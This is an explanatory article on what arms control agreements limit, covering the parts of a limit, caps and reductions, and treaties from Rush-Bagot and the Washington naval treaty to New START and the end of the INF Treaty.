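# What arms control agreements limit, and why limits are hard to set on new and privately owned technologies

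## What arms control is and what a limit consists of

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Most of it consists of written agreements in which states restrict their own forces because their rivals do the same. The United States and Britain agreed in 1817 to keep only a handful of small warships on the Great Lakes. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed on how large a battleship fleet each could have. From the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of treaties on nuclear missiles, and most states have since joined conventions that prohibit chemical and biological weapons. Some agreements don't restrict weapons and only require governments to keep each other informed.

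A limit is any agreed restriction on what a state may hold, build, test, deploy, transfer or do. Limits vary widely in what they require, and a state may accept one kind of limit on a weapon but refuse another.

### The definition of 1961

The standard definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. It covers "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that serve to reduce the likelihood of war, its scope and violence if it comes, and the political and economic costs of preparing for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties for the US Congress, still relies on this definition.

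The definition specifies the aims of arms control but not the means, so it does not require fewer weapons. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), Schelling had already complained that people spoke of armaments as if they could only go up or down. He thought it an open question whether rivals should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms, different arms, or "arrangements superimposed on existing armaments". He was worried about surprise attack. If each side can destroy the other's missiles on the ground, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, and may do so only because it expects the other to. Missiles that can survive an attack remove much of that reason, even if they cost more and the number of warheads stays the same. It is hard to say in advance which weapons will have this effect. Schelling noted that a missile submarine could be seen as a safe reserve for retaliation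 or as a good way to get close for a strike without warning.

*The Foundations of Arms Control* (Daase and Kuhn, 2025), a European teaching text, makes the same point with a simpler case, the hotline between governments. A hotline lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding but leaves both sides' arsenals unchanged. It also costs money, so the three aims can conflict.

The Congressional Research Service uses "disarmament" more narrowly than "arms control", to mean the complete elimination of certain military capabilities. But according to the historian Richard Dean Burns, in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the United Nations applies "disarmament" to everything from small steps that build confidence to the abolition of all arms. The phrase "arms control" also caused confusion in translation. The Russian word *kontrol* means only checking or counting, and the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*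 recounts that Soviet diplomats took the Western phrase to mean a wish to inspect Soviet weapons without giving any up.

A more serious complaint about the 1961 definition concerns the word "cooperation". In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer separates three purposes, each based on a different view of what causes war. People who blame arms makers and militarist culture want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, and so would restrict those weapons. Those who blame aggressive states want treaties that put those states at a disadvantage. Maurer's example of this third purpose is the ten-to-six ratio in naval strength that the United States and Britain secured over Japan between the world wars. He concludes that arms control is not purely cooperative. That seems right, but it hardly weakens the 1961 definition, because two governments can each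 seek an advantage in a bargain that both prefer to no bargain. The definition fits much less well where a victor dictates terms to a defeated enemy.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements between two or more states since 1713, when France agreed in the Treaty of Utrecht to raze the fortifications of Dunkirk. That is fewer than one a year, and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her data include limits on conventional arms, bans on chemical and biological weapons, treaties that end wars, and demilitarized zones. They also include terms that winners imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states on fairly good terms, since allies may later become enemies.

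She leaves out anything unwritten. Schelling counted the pause in nuclear testing then under way as arms control, although no one had signed anything, because each side was abstaining only as long as the other did. So the figure of 225 understates how much restraint the 1961 definition covers. It also includes some imposed settlements that a strict reading of "cooperation" would exclude.

### The parts of a limit

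A limit has six parts: the unit of account (the thing the treaty counts), the level allowed, the stage of the weapon's life that the treaty restricts, the parties, the duration and the means of checking compliance.

The Great Lakes agreement of 1817, known as Rush-Bagot, shows how briefly a treaty can set a unit, a level and a restricted activity. Burns reports that each country could keep one vessel on Lake Ontario, two on the upper lakes and one on Lake Champlain. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one eighteen-pound cannon. The unit was the armed vessel, the level was four per country, and the restricted activity was keeping such vessels on those waters. The agreement did not cover forts on the shore, and fort-building continued. There were also violations of the naval terms, and during the American Civil War the US Senate voted to end the agreement. Burns still ranks it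 as the most enduring American arms control undertaking and says it saved both countries a great deal of money.

An invented weapon helps show how much each part of a limit matters. Suppose two rivals, Norland and Sudland, both operate a small uncrewed submarine called the Lamprey. Norland has 100 boats with two torpedoes each, for a total of 200. Sudland has 60 larger boats with six torpedoes each, for a total of 360.

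The choice of unit and level determines which country must make cuts. An equal ceiling of 80 boats forces Norland to scrap 20 and lets Sudland build 20 more. An equal ceiling of 250 torpedoes forces Sudland to give up 110 and lets Norland add 50. Both proposals set equal limits, but each government will find one of them grossly unfair. The treaty also needs a counting rule, which sets how many units each object counts as. If Norland's boats have racks for four torpedoes but sail with two, a rule that counts racks doubles Norland's total to 400.

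The limit can be set below, at or above what the parties already have. They could freeze the present numbers, set the ceiling of 80 boats each, go down to zero, or agree on 150 each, which is more than either side owns. A limit of 150 might still be useful if each side expects the other to build 500.

Then comes the stage. Donald Brennan, who edited another of the founding books of 1961, included "the development, deployment, and utilization" of forces in arms control along with their amount and kind, in a passage that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints. For the Lamprey there are at least seven places to intervene:

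- A limit on research would stop work on the next model.
- A limit on testing would allow design work but forbid sea trials, so that neither navy could be sure a new model worked.
- A limit on production would close the shipyards and leave existing boats in service.
- A limit on possession would reach the boats themselves.
- A limit on deployment might keep them in port, or out of one strait.
- A limit on transfer would forbid sales to other countries.
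- A limit on use might rule out attacks on merchant ships and touch nothing else.

A state can comply fully with any one of these limits and still do as it likes at the other six stages. A ban on use, in particular, lets both sides keep their fleets, which remain available if either decides to break the ban.

It matters which states join a treaty, because those outside it are not bound by its limits. If a third country, Ostland, has 20 boats and does not sign, it can build 200 while the other two are limited to 80. If it does sign, the three must decide whether Ostland gets the same ceiling or stays at 20. A treaty open to all states could instead let present owners keep their boats while all other states promise never to acquire any. This is non-proliferation, which limits the number of states that have a weapon instead of the number of weapons. Daase and Kuhn point out that such an arrangement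 is always unequal, and that the states without the weapon tend to resent it.

An agreement can last for a fixed term, say ten years, or have no end date. Schelling urged caution about permanent limits because the analysis behind a limit goes out of date quickly. A satellite that reassures both sides because it gives warning of attack may prove a year later to be an excellent aid to targeting. A short term allows for such surprises, but it also lets each side spend the final years preparing its shipyards to build once the limit expires.

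The last part is verification, which means checking that the parties keep to an agreement, either through a state's own intelligence or with the other side's cooperation. Norland can count Sudland's boats by satellite when they are tied up at a pier, or ask Sudland to declare how many it has. If the treaty counts torpedoes, neither method will satisfy a suspicious navy, and inspectors will have to go aboard. How a limit is verified therefore depends a good deal on the unit it counts. Some agreements have no inspections, and some are not even formal treaties (Larsen and Wirtz, 2009, *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*). The Congressional Research Service describes critics who argue that, without strict enforcement, the United States will keep its promises while others break theirs.

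Two units, four levels, seven stages, three sets of parties, two durations and three means of checking can be combined into 1,008 possible agreements about the Lamprey, a single small submarine. Many of these make no sense, because there are no boats to count at the research stage. But "a treaty on the Lamprey" could still mean hundreds of different things, and two governments that both say they favour one may find no version that both would sign.

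### Four kinds of limit

Sorting limits by what they require a state to do gives four kinds.

| Kind | What the parties agree to | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap | Stay under a ceiling on the number, size or performance of something they may keep | New START (2010): at most 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each for the United States and Russia |
| Reduction | Bring existing holdings down to a lower level by a set date | INF Treaty (1987): the United States and the Soviet Union destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
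| Prohibition | Not have a weapon, or not carry on an activity, either anywhere or in a named place | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
| Confidence-building measure | Exchange information, give notice or stay in contact, without limiting forces | The hotline between Washington and Moscow |

The fourth kind is a limit only in a loose sense, because it restricts what a state may keep secret or do without warning but not the state's forces. Two of the examples are no longer in effect. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, and New START expired in February 2026.

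Burns instead sorts arms control into six categories, including geographical demilitarization, control of the arms trade and the laws of war, and he concedes that they overlap. The four categories in the table also overlap, because treaties combine them. The Treaty of Versailles capped the size of the German army, demilitarized certain zones, and prohibited Germany from making military aircraft, submarines and tanks. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 reduced the number of battleships, set ratios for the fleets that remained, regulated the design of future ships, and restricted bases in the central Pacific.

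The line between a reduction and a prohibition is not always sharp either. EUNPDC eLearning's *How to control?*, a chapter of the same course as Daase and Kuhn's text, treats total elimination as a numerical limit "set at zero". A state that must destroy its last weapon of a type by a set date ends up with none, as it would under a prohibition. But a duty only to destroy 100 Lampreys does not stop Norland from building new ones the following year, and it does not apply to a country that never had any. A prohibition covers both cases. The INF Treaty therefore obliged the parties to destroy the missiles they had and also banned them from having such missiles afterwards.

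### Distinctions that cut across the four kinds

A limit may be quantitative or qualitative. The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990 and now defunct, set mostly quantitative limits. According to EUNPDC eLearning, NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each have up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 heavy artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The INF Treaty set a qualitative limit, based on the range of a missile. Rush-Bagot combined the two, limiting both the number of vessels and their tonnage. Qualitative rules become more important where there is nothing to count. For instance, a weapon's ability to pick its own targets may depend on its software, which counting hardware will not reveal.

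Limits also differ in legal force. A ratified treaty legally binds a state, while a political commitment rests on the expectation that others will reciprocate. Governments choose political commitments when they are in a hurry, expect a fight over ratification at home, or want to be able to withdraw easily. George W. Bush at first planned to cut American nuclear forces without a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, he put the cuts into one in 2002 only because Russia insisted. The treaty turned reductions he had already offered into a legal obligation, though a less detailed one than those in earlier treaties.

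The third distinction is timing. Most agreements deal with weapons that armies already have. Preventive arms control aims to limit weapons before they are produced or deployed, and it is rare because states dislike giving up a possible advantage. According to EUNPDC eLearning, the only agreement that could reasonably count as preventive and has survived since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 is the Outer Space Treaty, which keeps weapons of mass destruction out of space. That count looks too strict, since the Seabed Treaty of 1971 also banned nuclear weapons from the seabed, where nobody had yet stationed any, but preventive agreements are still rare.

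All of this assumes that the parties can say which objects are weapons. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, makes that difficult. Suppose energy companies begin to buy the Lamprey's hull, without torpedoes, to inspect pipelines. A ceiling of 80 hulls would then either include the companies' boats or require a way to tell them from the navy's at a distance. The negotiators could count torpedoes instead, since the companies don't need them, but someone would have to board the boats to do so.

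## Caps: ceilings on numbers, size and performance

A cap restricts only what the treaty counts, so a state that has reached the ceiling can still add military strength in other forms, and states often do.

The strength of a force is, very roughly, the number of weapons multiplied by what each weapon can do. A treaty can cap either factor and leave the other free. SALT I, the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, capped the number of missile launchers but hardly restricted what each missile carried. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped the size of a nuclear test but not the number of tests. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped both factors for battleships, but for cruisers it capped only the size and guns of each ship, and the signatories then competed to build more cruisers.

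### Battleships and cruisers after 1922

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty in February 1922, when the first three were in an expensive battleship race. The treaty measured ships in tons of standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel helped navies that had to cross oceans, because the fuel their ships carried for long voyages did not count toward their tonnage.

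| Type of ship | Total tonnage for each navy | Largest single ship | Largest gun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battleships and battlecruisers | US and Britain 525,000; Japan 315,000; France and Italy 175,000 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | US and Britain 135,000; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 | 27,000 tons, with a few exceptions up to 33,000 | 8 inches |
| Cruisers and smaller warships | No ceiling | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

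At 35,000 tons per ship, the limits in the first row allow fifteen battleships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan and five each for France and Italy. These ceilings were far below what the leading navies had planned. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap thirty American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. From the signing until the treaty expired at the end of 1936, the United States, Britain and Japan laid down only two battleships, HMS *Nelson* and HMS *Rodney*, both of which the treaty expressly allowed.

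The treaty set no limit on total cruiser tonnage because France would not accept a low ceiling on submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the smaller ships it would need to hunt them. It limited only the size of each cruiser, to 10,000 tons. That roughly matched Britain's Hawkins class, which was among the largest afloat and which the British wanted to keep. Most cruisers of the time were much smaller, but within a few years 10,000 tons had become the normal size, because admirals had to assume that any smaller cruiser they ordered would one day meet a full-sized one.

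Japan built twelve of these heavy cruisers in the 1920s and early 1930s, and Britain and Australia built fifteen. The US Congress authorized eight in 1924 and fifteen more in 1929. Rivals could count one another's ships without inspectors but could not verify their weight, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over 10,000 tons. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to cap cruisers but ended without agreement. Britain wanted about seventy, most of them small, to guard its trade routes. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted fewer, larger ships with long range.

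The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped heavy cruisers at eighteen for the United States, fifteen for Britain and twelve for Japan. It defined a heavy cruiser as one with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan then designed the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and later replaced the turrets with ones carrying 8-inch guns. The United States responded to the Mogami class by building cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns. The treaty also exempted warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built torpedo boats just under that weight and put so many weapons on them that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934.

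The cap on battleships still had an effect, because navies were now competing in heavy cruisers, which cost a fraction as much as battleships and could not stand up to them in a fight. But each time negotiators set a new limit, the competition moved to ships just below it.

### A freeze on launchers and a ceiling on explosions

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972. One restricted missile defences. The other, a five-year Interim Agreement, froze the number of offensive missile launchers and is what people usually mean by SALT I. It counted launchers, meaning underground silos and submarine missile tubes, because satellites could count silos and watch submarines being built.

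The United States and the Soviet Union could not start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972, which left them with 1,054 and about 1,618 respectively. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each had to retire older launchers to go above 656 and 740 respectively. Before any such replacements, the Soviet Union therefore had about 650 more launchers in total than the United States.

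The Nixon administration accepted the lower number because counting launchers left out areas in which the United States was ahead. The agreement did not cover bombers, and it counted each launcher as one however many warheads its missile carried. The Americans had already begun to fit missiles with several warheads. Many senators were still unhappy. At Senator Henry Jackson's urging, Congress asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union.

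The two sides then competed over what went into the launchers. The agreement let each side enlarge its silos by up to 15 percent, and the Soviet Union used its existing silos for a new missile, the SS-19, that could lift about three times as much as the one it replaced. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a critical history from the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, points out that Moscow sharply increased the number and lethality of its warheads after 1972, contrary to what American officials expected. American warhead numbers also rose steeply, and the agreement forbade neither increase. The episode is at least as clear evidence that launchers were a poor thing to count as it is evidence about Soviet good faith. Negotiators later tried another measure in START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which capped the total throw-weight of each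 side's deployed missiles, meaning the payload they can lift, at 3,600 metric tons (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*).

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, is a cap on performance. It forbids underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The two sides could still test as often as they liked, and could test a larger design at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield. But they could not test a new high-yield warhead at full scale. This restriction mattered less than it might have, because more accurate missiles had already reduced the need for very large explosions.

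Performance caps are hard to check because they limit quantities that must be estimated rather than counted. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for example, capped the yield of underground nuclear tests, which each side estimated from seismic waves. An explosion sends out stronger waves in hard rock than in soft, so the same reading in Nevada and in Kazakhstan could mean different yields. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the government had misjudged the rock. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two sides had agreed on measurements at the test site. A cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, would also rely on estimates.

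### New START and the bomber that counts as one

New START was in force from 2011 to 2026. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set three ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

Each ceiling restricts something the others do not. With only the 1,550 limit, a state could keep hundreds of empty silos and submarine tubes ready to fill on the day it left the treaty. The 800 limit makes that harder. The treaty does not limit the number of spare missiles in storage, which matter much less without spare launchers to fire them from. A missile comes under the treaty's rules when it first leaves the factory, and a silo does when workers first install and close its door.

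The treaty counts the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and check. But each deployed heavy bomber counts as one warhead, however many it can carry.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, lists 20 deployed American B-2 bombers, which can carry 16 bombs each, and 46 deployed B-52s. Suppose each B-52 carries 20 weapons, the top of the range that the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives for heavy bombers. The fleet could then carry 20 × 16 + 46 × 20 = 1,240 weapons, but it counts as 66 under the treaty because each bomber is counted as one warhead.

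*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* estimates that the country has about 1,370 warheads on missiles and another 300 weapons at bomber bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of the treaty's expiry, puts the number of weapons available for the bombers at up to 800. So the same force has at least three totals:

| What the count includes | Missile warheads | Bomber weapons | Total |
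| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New START rule, one per bomber | 1,370 | 66 | 1,436 |
| Weapons stored at bomber bases | 1,370 | 300 | 1,670 |
| Every available bomber weapon, loaded | 1,370 | 800 | 2,170 |

Only the first total is under 1,550, and it is the only one with legal meaning. The United States could have loaded all 800 weapons without changing its treaty count.

An outside estimate for Russia also exceeds the official count. Russia last declared 1,549 warheads, in September 2022, one below the ceiling. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, partly because it includes some 200 weapons at bomber bases. Its figure for missiles alone is 1,596, slightly over the limit. Kristensen and colleagues still judge that Russia appears to have stayed below the limit, and an outside estimate is hardly precise enough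 to show that Russia exceeded it by 46 warheads.

The bomber rule has a practical origin. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector who counted the weapons on board would find none. According to the Arms Control Association, the parties chose the figure of one warhead per bomber arbitrarily. Leniency with bombers also makes strategic sense. They take hours to reach their targets and their crews can turn back, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack, the danger that worried Schelling most.

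The bomber rule made it difficult to say how much the treaty cut. Its predecessor, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, had set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. The new limit of 1,550 warheads is about 30 percent below the top of that range but less than nine percent below the bottom, as the New Paradigms Forum objected at the time in *The “New START” Agreement*. The forum added that the bomber rule might mean no real cut in deployed weapons.

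New START also left some categories of weapon uncapped. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), officials in the first Trump administration complained that Russia was developing new kinds of long-range weapon that would not count toward the limits, and was modernizing and expanding its stockpile of shorter-range nuclear weapons. The new long-range weapons may be another case, like the cruisers, of states building what a treaty doesn't cap. The shorter-range stockpile is a weak example. Kristensen and colleagues note that the US government's estimate of it has fallen from 2,000–4,000 warheads some fifteen years ago to 1,000–2,000 more recently, and that a large increase predicted by the US military five years ago has not happened. A state may not think it worth the money to build more of the weapons a treaty leaves uncapped.

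### Parity between unlike forces and among three powers

Rivals usually want a cap to leave them equal, but in 1972 a ceiling on any single quantity would have seemed to put either the United States or the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. Geography also complicates parity. The Washington treaty allowed Japan three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage, but Japan had to defend only the western Pacific, while the US Navy had two oceans to cover. American planners thought the ratio gave Japan a good chance of winning in its own waters, though many Japanese officers considered it an insult.

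New START dealt with unlike forces by letting each side choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers under common ceilings. That works for two powers of similar size, but not for three. The United States now worries about facing Russia and China together. Russia, when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023, said that any further talks would have to involve Britain and France. Suppose that the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on as many as the United States, Britain and France combined:

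US ≥ Russia + China

Russia ≥ US + Britain + France

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives 0 ≥ China + Britain + France, so both demands can be met only if those three countries have no nuclear weapons.

China objects to equal ceilings and refuses to join talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. An equal ceiling near current American and Russian levels would allow China to build up, while one at China's present level would require very deep cuts from the other two. Unequal ceilings would lock in China's inferiority by treaty. An alternative to parity is to judge limits only by whether each state could retaliate after the worst attack it might face. That standard doesn't need equal numbers, but it is much harder to write into a treaty or defend in a legislature, as Senator Jackson's success in 1972 suggests.

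### Gray's objection

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails where it is needed, because hostile states won't accept limits that hurt them. States on good terms can agree on limits but don't need them. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) applies this argument to the present. He says the United States neither wants nor needs an arms treaty with Britain or France, while Russia and China are arming to overturn the existing order and would not agree to give up the weapons they need to do so.

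A related complaint is that caps only record what the parties already planned. In 2010, critics of New START told Congress that Russia's forces would probably shrink with or without it. SALT I fits this complaint well on the American side, since the United States had stopped adding ICBM launchers in 1967, five years before it promised to build no more. The Washington treaty fits it badly, because governments scrapped half-built battleships to comply, although Congress might never have paid to finish all the American ones. Gray's argument fits the end of that treaty better. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, three years after it had invaded Manchuria, when its aims in Asia no longer fitted the ratio.

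Defenders of caps reply that a ceiling close to existing plans is still useful because it lets each side rely on the other's plans. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, testified in 2019 that New START's limits made the future size and structure of Russian forces predictable. The Federation of American Scientists argues that both countries planned their modernization programmes assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's levels. Without that assurance, a planner has to prepare for the largest force the rival could field, which is expensive. Contrary to Gray, a Biden administration official said that the treaty made "even more sense when the relationship with Russia is adversarial".

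The savings from the 1922 limits are easy to see because countries no longer had to finish ships they were already building. New START's savings come from weapons that nobody ordered, and nobody can say firmly how much those would have cost.

New START's last years count against the strong form of Gray's view. From 2022 Russia was fighting a major war against a country that the United States was arming, yet it seems to have stayed at or very near the limits. The State Department had high confidence that Russia did not exceed them on a large scale in 2024, though it thought Russia may have gone over by a small number for part of the year. But we would also expect this if the limits never constrained Russia. In a few decades, historians may get each side's secret force plans from before the treaty, which would help distinguish the two explanations by showing whether the ceiling was lower than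 what each side meant to build.

A quicker test is to see what happens after a cap lapses. If the cap was holding forces down, numbers should rise, along with spending to guard against the other side. If it only recorded what each side already planned, both should stay about the same. American behaviour will be hard to interpret, because China's build-up gives the United States a separate reason to add warheads. Russia has no comparable second rival, so a large Russian increase would be better evidence that the cap had restrained forces. If either country's numbers stay flat, the evidence will be ambiguous, since each side may be holding back only for as long as the other does.

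### What has limited the two forces since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic forces without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The United States gave no formal answer before the treaty expired. Kristensen and colleagues report that a State Department official rejected the offer afterwards and called New START a "bad deal".

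What remains is a conditional Russian promise. Isachenkov (2026), in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe the caps as long as the United States did not exceed them. The United States has made no matching public pledge. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called the limits "no longer relevant in 2026" because of the growth of another nuclear arsenal, a remark that Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, quotes with approval. DiNanno also said that the United States was ready to expand its forces "if directed by the President", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?*

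There is a precedent for observing limits without a treaty in force. When SALT I's freeze expired in October 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would continue to respect it, but they were then well into negotiations on a successor. There are no negotiations now. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia stopped sending data in 2023. Each side now depends on its own satellites and other intelligence, which are good at finding silos and submarines but much worse at showing how many warheads a missile carries.

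Practical obstacles also slow both sides down. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each could add to the weapons it already has:

| Force | United States | Russia | How quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Years |
| Submarines | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | 200–300 | Months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |

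Loading every missile and bomber to capacity could nearly double both arsenals. The Federation thinks this is very unlikely, partly because a submarine whose missiles are all fully loaded can no longer fire a small salvo, and partly because live weapons on bombers are more exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks.

*After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) describes a requirement from Congress to restore the nuclear role of 30 B-52s that the Air Force had converted to conventional use under the treaty. Congress has also provided $62 million for work on reopening submarine missile tubes. These steps make a later increase easier but are not yet an increase. In July, according to Mamrov (2026) of the Russian state broadcaster's news site Vesti, Russia's envoy in Geneva acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, but complained that it had confirmed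 it was ready to draw on its reserve and convert aircraft.

Diplomacy has not produced a replacement. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Putin originally offered to keep to the limits only for the year to February 2027, and he has said that he will then consider whether to continue.

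## Reductions: destroying what already exists

A reduction obliges a state to destroy weapons it has already paid for and to convince a rival that it has done so, whereas a state can often comply with a cap by doing nothing. Reductions therefore require an agreed baseline, a schedule, a definition of "destroyed", and some proof that the objects destroyed were real weapons.

The baseline matters most because inspectors work out what a state has left by subtracting what they saw destroyed from it. Any error in the baseline therefore carries over in full to the remainder, however closely they watched. Suppose Norland has 110 Lampreys, declares only 100 and scraps all 100 in front of inspectors. The hidden ten hardly mattered when they were 9 percent of its fleet, but if Sudland has honestly scrapped all of its own, they are now the only Lampreys left at sea.

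### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty came out of a missile competition in Europe. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there from 1983, while offering talks. In 1981, before any of the American missiles had arrived, Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. Perkovich says in *No Losers*, a paper on the future of arms control, that the Pentagon official Richard Perle pressed for this offer because an administration that seemed to want arms control could more easily get money for new weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the offer six years later, when the United States had missiles in Europe to trade.

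The INF Treaty covered nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but not missiles carried by ships or aircraft. Because an inspector cannot see a missile's range, the treaty text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, defines it as the longest distance flown in any test for a new type of ballistic missile, and as the distance the missile could fly before running out of fuel for a cruise missile.

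For the baseline, the two governments exchanged lists of what they had on 1 November 1987, with the location of each base.

| Declared holdings | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate-range missiles (over 1,000 km) | 689 | 826 |
| Shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 km) | 170 | 926 |
| Launchers for both | 283 | 845 |

These missiles add up to 2,611. The two sides eventually eliminated 2,692, mainly because the later figure includes 80 cruise missiles of a type the Soviet Union had tested but never deployed.

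In the summer of 1988 inspectors had 60 days to check what each side had declared under the INF Treaty. According to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, American teams made 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, and together they recorded 7,681 items. The inspectors could visit only declared sites. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a type of missile the Soviet Union had finished destroying the year before. Moscow said it had handed over the East German missiles before the treaty. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The treaty bound only the two superpowers, and according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty* the other owners destroyed their missiles by their own decision between 1991 and 2002, outside the treaty's verification system.

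The schedule gave both sides 18 months to eliminate shorter-range missiles and three years for the rest. Because the Soviet Union had about a thousand more missiles to destroy, the treaty also set an equal interim limit, so that neither side had to go to zero while the other still held a large force. After 29 months, each side's deployed intermediate-range missiles could carry no more than 180 warheads, the number carried by 60 SS-20s or 180 American cruise missiles.

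A separate protocol defined "destroyed" for each type of missile. Crews burned or blew up rocket stages and sawed cruise missiles in half lengthwise. They had to cut launcher parts at places that were "not assembly joints", so that nobody could bolt them together again. Each side could put 15 missiles in museums and destroy up to 100 by launching them. Neither side could collect flight data from these launches, because they would then have doubled as tests. The protocol exempted the nuclear warhead and the guidance system, which the owner removed and kept.

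Inspectors also had to confirm that the missile being destroyed was a real SS-20. Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American inspection agency, describes the first elimination in *The INF Treaty*. The Soviets opened both ends of the missile's canister, and his team measured the missile inside before it was destroyed. They had reference measurements to compare against because an American team had earlier measured one randomly chosen missile of each type.

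The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections*, a chapter of the same history, lists 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles for destruction, and the last were destroyed by May 1991. To guard against new production, American inspectors also lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and watched its gates around the clock. The plant still assembled a permitted intercontinental missile, one stage of which looked like a stage of the banned SS-20. All inspection rights ended in 2001, after 13 years, but the treaty's missile ban had no end date.

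### Two accounts of the treaty's end

The American account centres on a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *INF Treaty*, the United States declared Russia in violation in 2014, announced a "material breach" in December 2018 and gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. The withdrawal took effect six months later. A State Department statement issued that day, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), dates the Russian programme to at least the mid-2000s. Inspections under the treaty had ended by then.

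The treaty let each side test sea- and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said that Russia had tested the 9M729 this way at well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher at less than 500 km, so that each test looked legal by itself.

*Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov’s opening remarks at the briefing* (2019) gave the Russian account three days after the treaty ended. Ryabkov said that Russia had neither designed nor tested the 9M729 for the prohibited range, that Washington had presented no evidence, and that it really wanted to free itself to build missiles. He also accused the United States of violations, above all at its missile defence site in Romania, where he said the Mk 41 launchers could fire cruise missiles.

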